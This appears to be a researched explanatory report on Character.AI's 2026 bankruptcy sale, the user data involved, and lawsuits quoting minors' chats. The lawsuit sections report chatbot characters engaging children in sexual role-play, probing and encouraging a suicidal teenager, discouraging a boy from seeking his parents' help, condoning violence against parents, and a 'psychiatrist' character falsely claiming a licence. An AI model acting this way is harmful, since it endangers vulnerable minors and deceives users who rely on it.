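# Minors' chats about sex, suicide and self-harm in the Character.AI data sale

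## Character.AI, its bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people hold long conversations with invented characters. The company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put the business up for sale, including its stored chats. In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). They also said the chats included explicit sexual conversations with children and talk of suicide and self-harm.

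A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction for the platform. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December and said that under-18 accounts would not pass to the buyer. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan L. Shannon. He had not ruled by 5 December and is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

### The service and its stored chats

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Its product is a companion chatbot, built for continuing personal conversation, often in the role of a friend, a partner or someone from a story. Each persona, called a character, has its own name, personality and opening scene. Users write most of the characters and publish them for others to talk to. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office press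 release *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists fictional and celebrity personas, children's cartoon characters, and characters that could present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

A user starts a conversation by picking a character and replying to its opening scene, and an AI model writes the character's responses. Much of it is role-play, in which the user and chatbot act out parts in a story with no natural end point. One story can run for weeks, sometimes months, and Character.AI keeps a copy of all of it, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). This storage lets users resume a story where they stopped. It also left the company with a large archive of chat histories, account details and related data by the time it went bankrupt.

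Character.AI has 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who typically spend about two hours a day on the platform. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) took those figures from a court filing by the US Trustee, the arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. The attorneys general counted 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Some people will have more than one account, but it is more likely that a great many of the accounts are dormant. Their owners may have left the service long ago and are the least likely to notice an announcement on the company's blog.

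In late 2025, before the bankruptcy, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and, as Giella records, described them as more conservative in many respects than what its peers were doing. It evidently did not delete all the existing chats, because about a year later the attorneys general still counted 2.1 million accounts of registered minors (account holders whose stated age was under 18, whatever their true age). Most of the open-ended chats in those accounts should therefore date from 2025 or earlier.

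### Why the company filed, and what the court can do

The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The legal problems included lawsuits by families over suicides and other harm. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company wrote that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash. The company hoped for a buyer who would keep the platform running, and said it would otherwise wind the platform down.

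Character.AI chose Chapter 11, which lets a bankrupt company keep operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells what it owns. The company sought a sale from the start, and Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows one with the judge's approval. According to the legal notice reproduced in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it asked to sell assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer in such a sale takes the assets without most of the old debts, which makes a troubled business much easier to sell.

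Such sales usually open with an offer from a stalking horse bidder, whom the seller picks before the auction. Other bidders have to beat that offer.

A bankrupt company is trying to raise money for its creditors, and most users of a chat app are not creditors. Bankruptcy law therefore provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman. *Explaining consumer privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ombudsman as a neutral expert who advises the court before a company sells customer data that its own policy protects. The ombudsman cannot block the sale. After hearing the advice, the judge may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

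### Two deals, only one of them for the platform

News reports have sometimes confused the sale of Character.AI's platform with an earlier deal with Disney. In October, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive and perpetual, which means Disney may use the technology indefinitely and others may use it too. The company could therefore still sell the platform to someone else.

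Of the two deals, the platform sale is the one that includes user data. It covers the running service, and the first offer included the users' chats, the AI models, the app and the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. The states objected to the two deals in separate filings, and the figures about minors are in the objection to the platform sale, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, a press release from the Oregon Department of Justice.

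### October: the states and the US Trustee step in

The states moved fast. On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general filed a notice setting out concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and calling for protections for children in any sale. Several of those states were already investigating Character.AI. No platform buyer had yet appeared, so the notice worked mainly as a warning to whoever might bid. (Massachusetts joined this first notice but is not among the 42 who signed in November.)

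On 27 October the US Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. The office cited minors' data and health information as reasons. Smalley reported that the office also called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous".

The states and the US Trustee won little at first. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon indicated that the court would overrule their objections to the bidding rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026), which cites the company's next filing. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community that relies on the legal news service MLex for this. The court approved the bidding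 rules on 4 November.

Within two weeks the court went further and ordered an appointment. The US Trustee selected Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy specialist, and Oregon's attorney general announced the choice on 18 November. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), Thomson is to review any proposed sale that involves user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information, or the AI assets and operation of the platform. This was a real gain for the states, but it came late. Thirteen days remained before the auction and nineteen before the hearing now scheduled, which is little time to examine an archive covering 21 million accounts.

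### November: an unknown bidder

Character.AI picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as stalking horse bidder for the platform on 14 November, a day after the company was formed in Delaware. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), Smirks and Pangs signed the contract on 16 November and owed a $1 million deposit two days later. It offered $10 million in cash and would take on certain liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported from the court papers that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and put no limit on how it could use or pass on the data after closing.

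On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. Companies do make such requests, and commercial secrecy can be a fair reason for them, but a court can hardly judge whether a buyer will handle children's chats responsibly if the people affected and the states representing them do not know who the buyer is.

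The attorneys general made that point, among others, in their 20 November objection to the sale of the platform and its user data. They noted that the contract named no parent company or investors, and that the only employee it required the buyer to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, deny it the $350,000 fee it would collect if someone outbid it, and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

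Most people heard of the objection a few days later, when Oregon publicised it on 23 November and California and Illinois followed on the 24th. The Illinois Attorney General's Office says the objection was filed on Monday the 23rd, but that is probably the date it was publicised rather than the filing date in the court record.

The states lost on the lead bidder almost at once. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs in that role on 24 November. But the judge had made disclosure of the backer a condition, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the privacy ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's designation.

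The two had withdrawn only their opposition to Smirks and Pangs opening the auction, a much smaller matter than the sale of the data. The states' main request, to leave out children's chats and attach conditions to the rest, was still undecided when bidding began.

### The auction and the price

The auction took place on 1 December, and Character.AI announced the outcome the next day (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, website, mobile apps and AI models. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million, along with some of the company's legal claims. A third bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is the backup and may buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs does not close.

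Two prices have been reported for the platform. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part, $24.7 million, while the company's announcement puts the whole bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The figures are consistent if the non-cash part is worth at least $7.3 million. Some of that may be liabilities the buyer agreed to take on, as it had in its first offer, but the announcement contains no breakdown.

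The cash part of the price alone is about two and a half times the opening bid, so the auction served the creditors well. The cash comes to less than $1.20 for each of the 21 million US accounts, but the price is a poor guide to the value of the chats because it also pays for a working app and the models behind it.

In the announcement, Character.AI told its critics that the transaction "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer." It said Smirks and Pangs would go on running the platform, and user information would move with it so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. This reasonably explains why an operating business would want the archive, but it does not fully answer the attorneys general, who objected to what the contract allowed the buyer to do after closing. A buyer who runs the app can also reuse or resell the data unless the contract or the court prevents it.

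At the hearing on 7 and 8 December, parties may still contest how the auction was conducted and any changes to the Smirks and Pangs contract. The company expects to close both deals around 31 December. Character.AI keeps the archive until the platform deal closes. In its October announcement, it reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

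## What the attorneys general say the archive holds

The attorneys general have described the archive in two court filings. Their October notice listed the data Character.AI held, and their November objection covered the data it proposed to sell. Their offices also issued press releases, and the November one from the Illinois Attorney General's Office has the fullest list of the data on offer. That list only partly overlaps with the October one, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises.

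| Type of data | Held in October, according to Bot Mutiny | For sale in November, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office |
|---|---|---|
| Text of chats | Yes | Yes |
| Account details or profile | Yes | Yes |
| Audio calls | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Device identifiers | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Behavioural data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Subscribers' payment information | Yes | Not mentioned |
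| IP addresses | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Other location data | Not mentioned | "Potentially" |
| Risk scores | Not mentioned | Yes |

The sale may have included items missing from the November list. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which draws on North Carolina's press release, describes the sale as covering nearly all of the company's private consumer data, so device identifiers and records of how people used the app were probably for sale too.

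### Sexual conversations

The Illinois Attorney General's Office says the chats for sale included some in which characters "drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations".

The claim that the archive holds minors' chats about sex, suicide and self-harm has good support, because families suing the company have quoted such chats in court. The evidence about who raised these subjects comes from individual chats. A stored transcript would normally show this, so Character.AI could check across its records, but the attorneys general gave no count. Who raised the subject matters a good deal for the company's legal liability but less for a child's privacy, because the buyer would hold the conversation either way.

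Illinois did not define "explicit". It described children's and adults' chats together, so its description doesn't show how many involve a child. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a civil suit filed in January against the company and its two founders, covers a wider range of sexual material, from unwanted remarks and advances to sexual role-play. It also lists other subjects that came up in minors' chats, including paedophilia, bullying, drugs and alcohol. Character.AI's filters meant to block harmful content, which Kentucky calls ineffectual, will have cut some conversations short, so the sexual chats in the archive probably range from suggestive to graphic.

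### Chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters

Users also confided in characters presented as professionals. The Illinois Attorney General's Office calls these "therapist" and "physician" characters "seemingly confidential advisors" and says users raised subjects with them including self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

Talking to a character on an entertainment app doesn't create the duty of confidentiality that a real therapist owes a patient, and Character.AI stored these conversations along with all the others. Pennsylvania's medical board has gone to court over one such character. Its petition of 1 May 2026, Bot Mutiny reports, alleged that the character presented itself as a licensed medical doctor.

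News reports have sometimes gone further than the releases. Hong wrote in *Fortune* that "kids" had told the therapist and physician characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Illinois attributes those chats to "users", without giving an age. Hong's version is plausible, though, because the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that characters claiming to be psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice.

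Much of this material is probably less dramatic. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's October release, mentions private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A teenager's messages to a character about a break-up or a quarrel at home would fit that description even if the teenager was never in danger. Some of the talk of suicide will also be part of a story and reveal little about the user's own state of mind.

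### Profiles, IP addresses and location

Each chat is linked to the user's profile, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. A buyer would receive conversations already sorted by account. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company collected users' chats, declared ages and measurements of each session, and used all of it for product analysis, personalisation and making money. If the profiles sold include declared ages, the buyer could find users registered as minors with a simple search.

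The chats also come with metadata, including IP addresses, which can point to an area and sometimes a household. Most online services log IP addresses.

The evidence on other location data is weaker than some reports suggest. Illinois wrote that the metadata included "potentially other location data", so there may be none. Hong, citing Connecticut's release, lists "location-related metadata" without the qualifier, and Bot Mutiny found "location metadata" in TechCrunch's list. These phrases may refer only to the rough location that an IP address gives. They could also refer to readings from a phone's location service, which would be far more precise, but the attorneys general have not said so.

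### Risk scores

According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, the sale included risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The office's release does not explain why the company flagged users, what scale it used or how many users have a score.

The scores could mean quite different things depending on why the company flagged users. Giella reported that earlier in 2026 the company outlined measures to direct users to support when they expressed thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and to monitor conversations more closely. Software has to detect such talk before it can respond, so the scores could plausibly measure suicide risk. If they do, they are close to health records, though not based on a clinician's judgement. But the company may equally have flagged people for breaking its rules, or for seeming younger than they said they were.

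In any of these cases, a score would make the archive easier to exploit. A buyer looking for vulnerable people could use the company's scores to narrow down the 21 million accounts instead of searching the chats. The scores may also be wrong. Role-play is probably particularly hard for automated systems to score, because a despairing line may come from a user in trouble or from someone writing a sad scene.

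Smirks and Pangs would be running the service, and a new operator that received the accounts without the scores might miss someone who needed help. That would justify giving the scores to the staff responsible for safety, but not letting the buyer use them for advertising or sell them.

According to the Illinois release, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not shared with the court, the states or users. The bidders may therefore already know more about the scores than the public does.

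### Voice calls

Users have been able to have voice calls with characters since June 2024, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. The October notice covers these calls. In Bot Mutiny's summary, the company's data includes "the text of conversations and audio calls", along with any mental health disclosures in them.

That phrase could mean transcripts or recordings of the calls. Character.AI may well have turned speech into text so that its AI model could answer, which would make transcripts more likely. It is unknown whether the company kept the audio. Recordings would be more sensitive, since a voice can identify a speaker and often reveals that the speaker is a child.

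The November list from Illinois does not mention voice data, but voice calls could contain some of the most sexual material in the archive. Kentucky's complaint quotes an assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that found teenagers could easily reach explicit role-play in voice mode.

### How the states' wording differs

The 42 offices evidently worked from shared text. Illinois and California describe the bidder in almost identical sentences, and Illinois and Oregon both say that the sale offers "no safeguards for the people whose conversations are being sold". The number of states repeating a claim therefore does not make it better supported. The attorneys general differ more in their personal statements.

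Oregon's Dan Rayfield spoke most directly about children. Duncan quotes him as saying that the app's users included "kids who talked about self-harm and suicide" and others who "were pulled into sexual conversations". In a statement carried by Giella, Maryland's Anthony G. Brown spoke more generally of children who had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

California's Rob Bonta focused on the sale. Hong quotes him calling it "appalling" that the company would auction IP addresses and chat histories with no protection for users, many of them children, and saying that such conduct broke federal and California law. The opening summary of the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) covers only the numbers of accounts and the metadata. Hong took the more technical items, including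 the risk scores, from Connecticut's release.

North Carolina used the strongest language. Its 30 November release, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, refers to "records of children's sexual exploitation and users' mental health crises".

### What "children's sexual exploitation" could mean

The phrase most likely refers to sexual chats between characters and children. The states had used the word in that sense in their October notice, which cited a 2024 lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The lawsuit alleged that a character had cultivated a "sexually exploitative relationship" with him. The Kentucky Attorney General likewise accuses the company of exposing minors to "sexual conduct and/or exploitation".

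It could also cover chats in which children told a character about abuse by a real person, which the releases do not discuss. The attorneys general have not reported finding such chats, but with more than two million accounts registered to minors, it would be surprising if there were none. These chats would be records of exploitation in the ordinary sense of the word. They might also be evidence of a crime, and the child may have told nobody else.

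Nothing in the states' descriptions suggests that the archive contains abuse images, though readers could easily take the phrase to mean that. Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a text-only conversation does not meet the definition. The crime of sexually exploiting a child also normally requires a human offender, and in most of these chats the other party was an AI model. Prosecutors would have to pursue the people who built or ran the service, and the attorneys general have not brought criminal charges in these filings.

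The cases against Character.AI are civil. Kentucky sued under laws including its consumer protection and data protection laws, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). LegalReader reports that the state wants penalties of at least $2,000 per violation. A win for Kentucky would establish that the company had treated consumers unlawfully, which is serious, but it would not establish a sexual offence against a child.

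Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a review of court records up to 25 October, found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. North Carolina's phrase is therefore an accusation, and it doesn't indicate how many records it covers.

### Where the two account figures come from

Both account figures in the November releases come from Character.AI's records. According to Bot Mutiny, the October notice cites Kentucky's complaint, which used those records to report more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025. More than 2.1 million of them, just under one in ten, had a declared age under 18.

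Kentucky blacked out the figures when it first filed the complaint on 8 January 2026. One paragraph of that version begins "As of March 2025" and is then redacted, which fits the cut-off date in the October notice. The state filed an unredacted version on 7 October, according to *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the copy of Kentucky's complaint attached to the October notice carried a court clerk's stamp of 7 October, although the suit dated from January. The states had most likely attached the new, unredacted version, which would explain the later date. If so, the account figures became public only five days before the company filed for bankruptcy.

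The figures are fairly good evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company tracked its number of US users by age group, including declared minors and children under 13, so it could produce such figures. A count for under-13s would be especially useful because federal law bars companies from sharing those children's personal information without a parent's verified permission. The Illinois release mentions that law but gives no figure for under-13s.

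### What the figures do and do not count

The figures count accounts created, but people have often described them differently. The Illinois and Oregon headings both refer to "21 million users' conversations", and Constantin wrote that more than 2.1 million of the accounts "belong to minors". The records show only a stated age, and one teenager may have opened several accounts or never sent a message.

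The 21.6 million figure includes dormant accounts. It is easy to confuse with the more than 20 million monthly active users that the October notice also cites, but that count excludes dormant accounts.

Figures from Kentucky allow a rough check on how many of the accounts were active. The Kentucky Lantern reported that tens of thousands of Kentuckians were active on the service, thousands of them under 18. Kentucky has about 1.35% of the US population, so its proportional share would be around 290,000 of all the accounts and 28,000 of those registered to minors. This suggests that no more than about a third of the accounts were active, though the estimate assumes that Kentuckians signed up at the national rate, and "active" can mean several things.

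Because of the cut-off date, the figures were also more than 20 months old by the time of the auction. Character.AI let under-18s hold open-ended chats until 24 November 2025, over eight months after the count ended, so the count misses teenagers who joined in that period. It also misses minors who gave an adult age. The number of people who used the service as children could therefore be well above 2.1 million, although duplicate and unused accounts inflate that figure.

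Some of the registered minors, including anyone who was sixteen and a half at the cut-off, are now adults, but their accounts may still contain chats from when they were fourteen or fifteen. In a passage of the November objection quoted by Hong, the attorneys general argued that state law protects users' chats that "were created when they were minors", whatever their age today.

No published figure shows how many of the accounts contain sexual or suicidal conversations. The total would be about 21,000 if 1% of the accounts registered to minors contain them, and about 420,000 if 20% do. Both rates are hypothetical, and the attorneys general have published nothing to suggest which is more accurate.

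Kentucky may have counted some of the chats. In the January version of its complaint, a passage about "chat threads" that "were found" on the service has words blacked out where a quantity and a subject would fit. Even with the exact number of threads, no one could estimate a rate for the whole archive without knowing how many threads the state searched and how it chose them.

### How far to trust the description

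The attorneys general are parties to the case and want the judge to restrict the sale, so they have a strong reason to put the most alarming contents first. But they can face sanctions for knowingly making false statements in court, which gives the filings somewhat more weight than the press releases.

The states' investigations go back to the 2024 lawsuit. The Illinois Attorney General says they "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations". According to Bot Mutiny, the states tried to negotiate terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

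The October notice came with more than 300 pages of attachments. Rijo lists three: Kentucky's complaint, the Pennsylvania medical board's petition and a 2024 complaint by families in Texas. All three are accusations by parties suing the company, and no court had tested the evidence in them, which includes quoted chats.

Kentucky appears to have seen some of the company's records. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the state's unredacted complaint describes conversations from 2025. According to 杨, the complaint also includes a message that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025. The state could hardly have found that message by browsing the app, so it probably came from the company or the user who wrote it. The complaint does not give the ages of everyone whose chats it quotes and alleges only that at least some were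 children.

The states' summaries can favor their own case, as their account of the privacy policy shows. Illinois wrote that Character.AI had told consumers their personal information would not be sold, and accurately quoted the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". That sentence does not necessarily rule out transferring the data to a new owner along with the business. In a separate article, Bot Mutiny argued that the policy makes no promise against such a transfer and says the opposite.

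The company does not seem to have publicly disputed what the archive contains. Bot Mutiny looked for a response to the November objection and had found none by 2 December. In its announcement that day, Character.AI disputed only how its critics had described the sale. When Kentucky sued in January, a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing the allegations" and had invested heavily in safety features for under-18s, according to LegalReader. Silence is weak evidence, because lawyers often advise a company facing lawsuits to say little. But the claims about IP addresses and risk scores are specific and concern the company's own systems, so it could easily have corrected them if they were wrong.

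In October 2026, Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour alleged in Kentucky's complaint and could not. This is some evidence that Character.AI's safety changes have improved the service, but the disputed chats date from 2025 or earlier, and a better filter does not remove them from the archive.

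## Chats quoted in lawsuits

Several families have sued Character.AI and quoted their children's chats in public court papers. These quotations are the closest look outsiders have had at the minors' conversations in the archive. The fullest accounts come from three cases, in Florida, Texas and Colorado. The states of Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued, but Kentucky blacked out its examples in the first published version of its lawsuit, and the chat in Pennsylvania's petition is an adult investigator's.

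The families' accounts are allegations. The company settled their suits in 2026, and no jury ever weighed the evidence.

### Sewell Setzer III, Florida

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) dates his first use of Character.AI to 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He used it for about ten and a half months, talking mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and grew most attached to one named after Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote under invented names, such as Aegon and Daenero, and had at least two usernames.

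Several characters took part in sexual role-play with Sewell. In one scene reproduced in the complaint, a character calls him "child" while kissing him. The complaint says he had mentioned his age in his chats.

At least once, he told the Daenerys character that he was having suicidal thoughts. The character kept bringing the subject up and asked whether he had a plan. When he voiced doubts, it replied that they were no reason to hold back. It questioned him as a worried partner might, and the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes it as saying, "I'm not gonna hate you for the answer". The complaint says the service neither offered him help nor alerted his parents.

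According to the police report, Sewell told the character he was coming home just before he died, and the character encouraged him. On its own, his message reads like an ordinary line from a love story. Someone who had read the earlier chats might have seen the danger, but software that checks one message at a time would probably have missed it.

Garcia learned what the chats contained only after her son's death. Her lawyers relied on the chats they could still open in the accounts they had identified, and attached one conversation with the Daenerys character in full. That transcript is better evidence than the screenshots because it shows what led up to each reply.

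Character.AI let users rewrite a character's reply and marked the result "edited". Some of Sewell's chats carry that mark, so it is not always certain whether he or the character wrote the words. Garcia could not see the original replies. She suggests in her complaint that they may have been more harmful than the edited ones, but they may also have been milder. The company should be able to check this in its own records.

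Sewell's journal supports the claim that he was deeply attached to the character. In late 2023 he saw a therapist five times, and the therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used Character.AI. The company therefore held an account of his state of mind that neither his therapist nor his parents had seen. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", which is hardly an exaggeration in her son's case.

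### Two children in Texas

The Texas suit, filed in December 2024, concerns two children identified only by their initials. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) quotes chats of J.F., an autistic boy who began using Character.AI in about April 2023, when he was 15. His mother, A.F., found the chats about seven months later and sued when he was 17.

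Self-harm came up in J.F.'s chats with several characters. One told him that it hurt itself when it was sad, and that it was confiding in him because it loved him. The complaint says he had not asked about self-harm. When he wrote that he planned to show his parents his own injuries so they could help, a character answered that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he agreed.

Other characters replied differently. One made him promise not to hurt himself again and suggested calling a hotline, and another scolded him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The complaint is somewhat more credible because it includes the first of these replies, which helps the company. The differing replies suggest that Character.AI had no consistent response to talk of self-harm at the time.

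The complaint makes sweeping claims of sexual abuse but quotes little to support them in J.F.'s case. In the one exchange it describes, a character playing his sister makes a sexual advance and continues after he objects. The exchange is short, but it is good evidence that a character could push sexual content on a boy who did not want it.

Many of the quoted messages are about J.F.'s parents, who limited his screen time. Characters called the parents controlling and useless. The suit's best-known claim is that one character condoned killing them, but the wording varies. The complaint alleges in a heading that the service "encouraged" J.F. to murder his parents, and in an earlier paragraph that it suggested killing them "might be a reasonable response" to their rules.

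The chats also contain private details about people who never used the service. They include the mother's household rules and a complaint about a pencil sharpener she forgot to buy. In other chats, characters used Bible passages to argue to a boy that Christians were hypocrites. His family went to church every Sunday. A character described as a psychologist told him it was almost as if his parents had stolen his childhood.

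A.F. had searched her son J.F.'s phone before and found nothing. In November 2023 she took it while he slept and found a message urging a sibling to download the app, with a screenshot of a chat. J.F. had changed the passcode on his iPad and refused to unlock it. According to the complaint, its examples are "just a fraction" of what the parents found, and only the company holds the remaining data. The company's record of his conversations is therefore probably much fuller than his family's.

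The second child, B.R., was 9 when an older child showed her the app. She used it for almost two years before her mother found out in October 2024. The complaint says that characters repeatedly exposed her to sexual interactions, but it quotes none of her chats, so this claim depends on the family's account. The complaint also presumes that she registered as older than she was. If she gave an adult age, she is not among the company's 2.1 million registered minors.

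### Juliana Peralta, Colorado

Juliana Peralta of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. She had used Character.AI for about three months, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209*. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), citing her parents' lawsuit, describes her as an honour-roll student who felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a video game character.

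The characters encouraged a girl to confide in them. One asked her for "a cute little secret" and promised not to tell anyone, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025). She went on to share fears about her friendships and relationships. Despite the character's promise, the company stored what she wrote.

Other characters had sexual conversations with her. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, which retells her case, describes chats with two of these characters, including one that wrote about violent and abusive acts. It also cites a CBS *60 Minutes* report that 10 to 20 characters had started sexually explicit chats with her.

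In about October 2023, Juliana told Hero that she was planning to write a suicide letter. According to Kentucky's summary of the *60 Minutes* report, she mentioned her suicidal intent 55 times, and the app never notified her parents or sought help for her. CBS News reported that the programme's staff read more than 300 pages of her conversations. If the count covers those pages, she raised it about once every five or six pages. Much of this was probably explicit enough for a simple word search to find, unlike Sewell's last message.

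Her parents had monitored what she did online but had never heard of Character.AI. After her death, police searched her phone and found the app open to a "romantic" conversation. Her mother then went through the chat records. Journalists also read the records at length, so the public account of this case relies less on extracts chosen by lawyers.

### What a quoted chat can prove

The transcripts are strong evidence that such conversations took place. The company held the originals, so it could easily have exposed a forgery.

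The chats quoted in these lawsuits don't show how common such chats are. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a legal group that represents families harmed by technology, helped bring all three cases, and lawyers choose clients with grave injuries and quote the worst messages. The group announced that it had filed two more suits in September 2025, on the same day as the Peralta case (Social Media Victims Law Center (2025)). Law360's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025) reported that a Virginia family sued that December over alleged sexual chats with an 11-year-old. Together, these suits concern seven children, on a service with more than two million accounts registered to minors.

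The quoted chats of Sewell, J.F. and Juliana are also old. They all date from between April 2023 and February 2024, when the service was new and had few protections for minors. Minors' chats from later in 2024 and in 2025 may be milder on average.

A transcript also cannot prove that a chat caused a death. The complaints describe children whose moods and behaviour worsened after they began using the app. The app may have harmed them, but unhappy children may also have been drawn to it and used it more as they got worse. Juliana already felt isolated when she turned to Hero, and J.F. had struggled at school years earlier. Both explanations could be partly true, and a character that discourages a child from seeking help could make an existing crisis worse.

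For the data sale, the cause matters much less, because the messages are private either way.

### Kentucky's blacked-out examples

Kentucky's January 2026 suit was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The public copy from January hides the examples that Kentucky did not take from other sources. Those examples could have filled some of the gaps left by the families' cases.

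The visible text mostly gives only the outline of each allegation. In one passage, several characters allegedly encouraged users to do something, but the next words are blacked out. In another, a character urges a user who is unhappy with their appearance to take a step that is also blacked out. The visible text doesn't include these users' ages or how long they had used the service. Oberoi's report on the unredacted version confirms that self-harm was among the subjects.

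The user who wrote to the help centre in March 2025 got an automated reply promising to look into the report. According to Kentucky's lawsuit, "another minor" complained in June, which suggests that the first user was also under 18. Kentucky redacted what each complaint was about, but the dates show that young users were reporting problems after the company had announced its main safety changes for teenagers.

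Much of the rest is second-hand, because Kentucky retells the Setzer and Peralta cases from the families' court papers and cites the Texas suit. The states attached both Kentucky's complaint and the Texas one to their October notice in the bankruptcy, so they presented some of the same evidence twice.

### Characters posing as doctors

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) helps explain why people would tell an entertainment app about their health. It describes a test in which one of the department's investigators opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

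That description presented the user as a patient before the chat began. The investigator said that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could judge whether medication might help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

He then asked about her qualifications. Emilie claimed a London medical degree, seven years in practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

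The investigator had asked a factual question that a worried patient might ask, and the character gave a false answer while still playing a doctor. Many users will understand that a character labelled as a doctor is fictional, and by then, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, the company had promised stronger disclaimers telling users not to rely on such characters for professional advice. But a general warning on the screen may do little to counter a direct assurance from the "doctor".

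Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026. The petition does not define an interaction, and one person could account for many, so the number of people who confided in the character is unknown. The chat quoted in the petition was not with a real patient, let alone a child.

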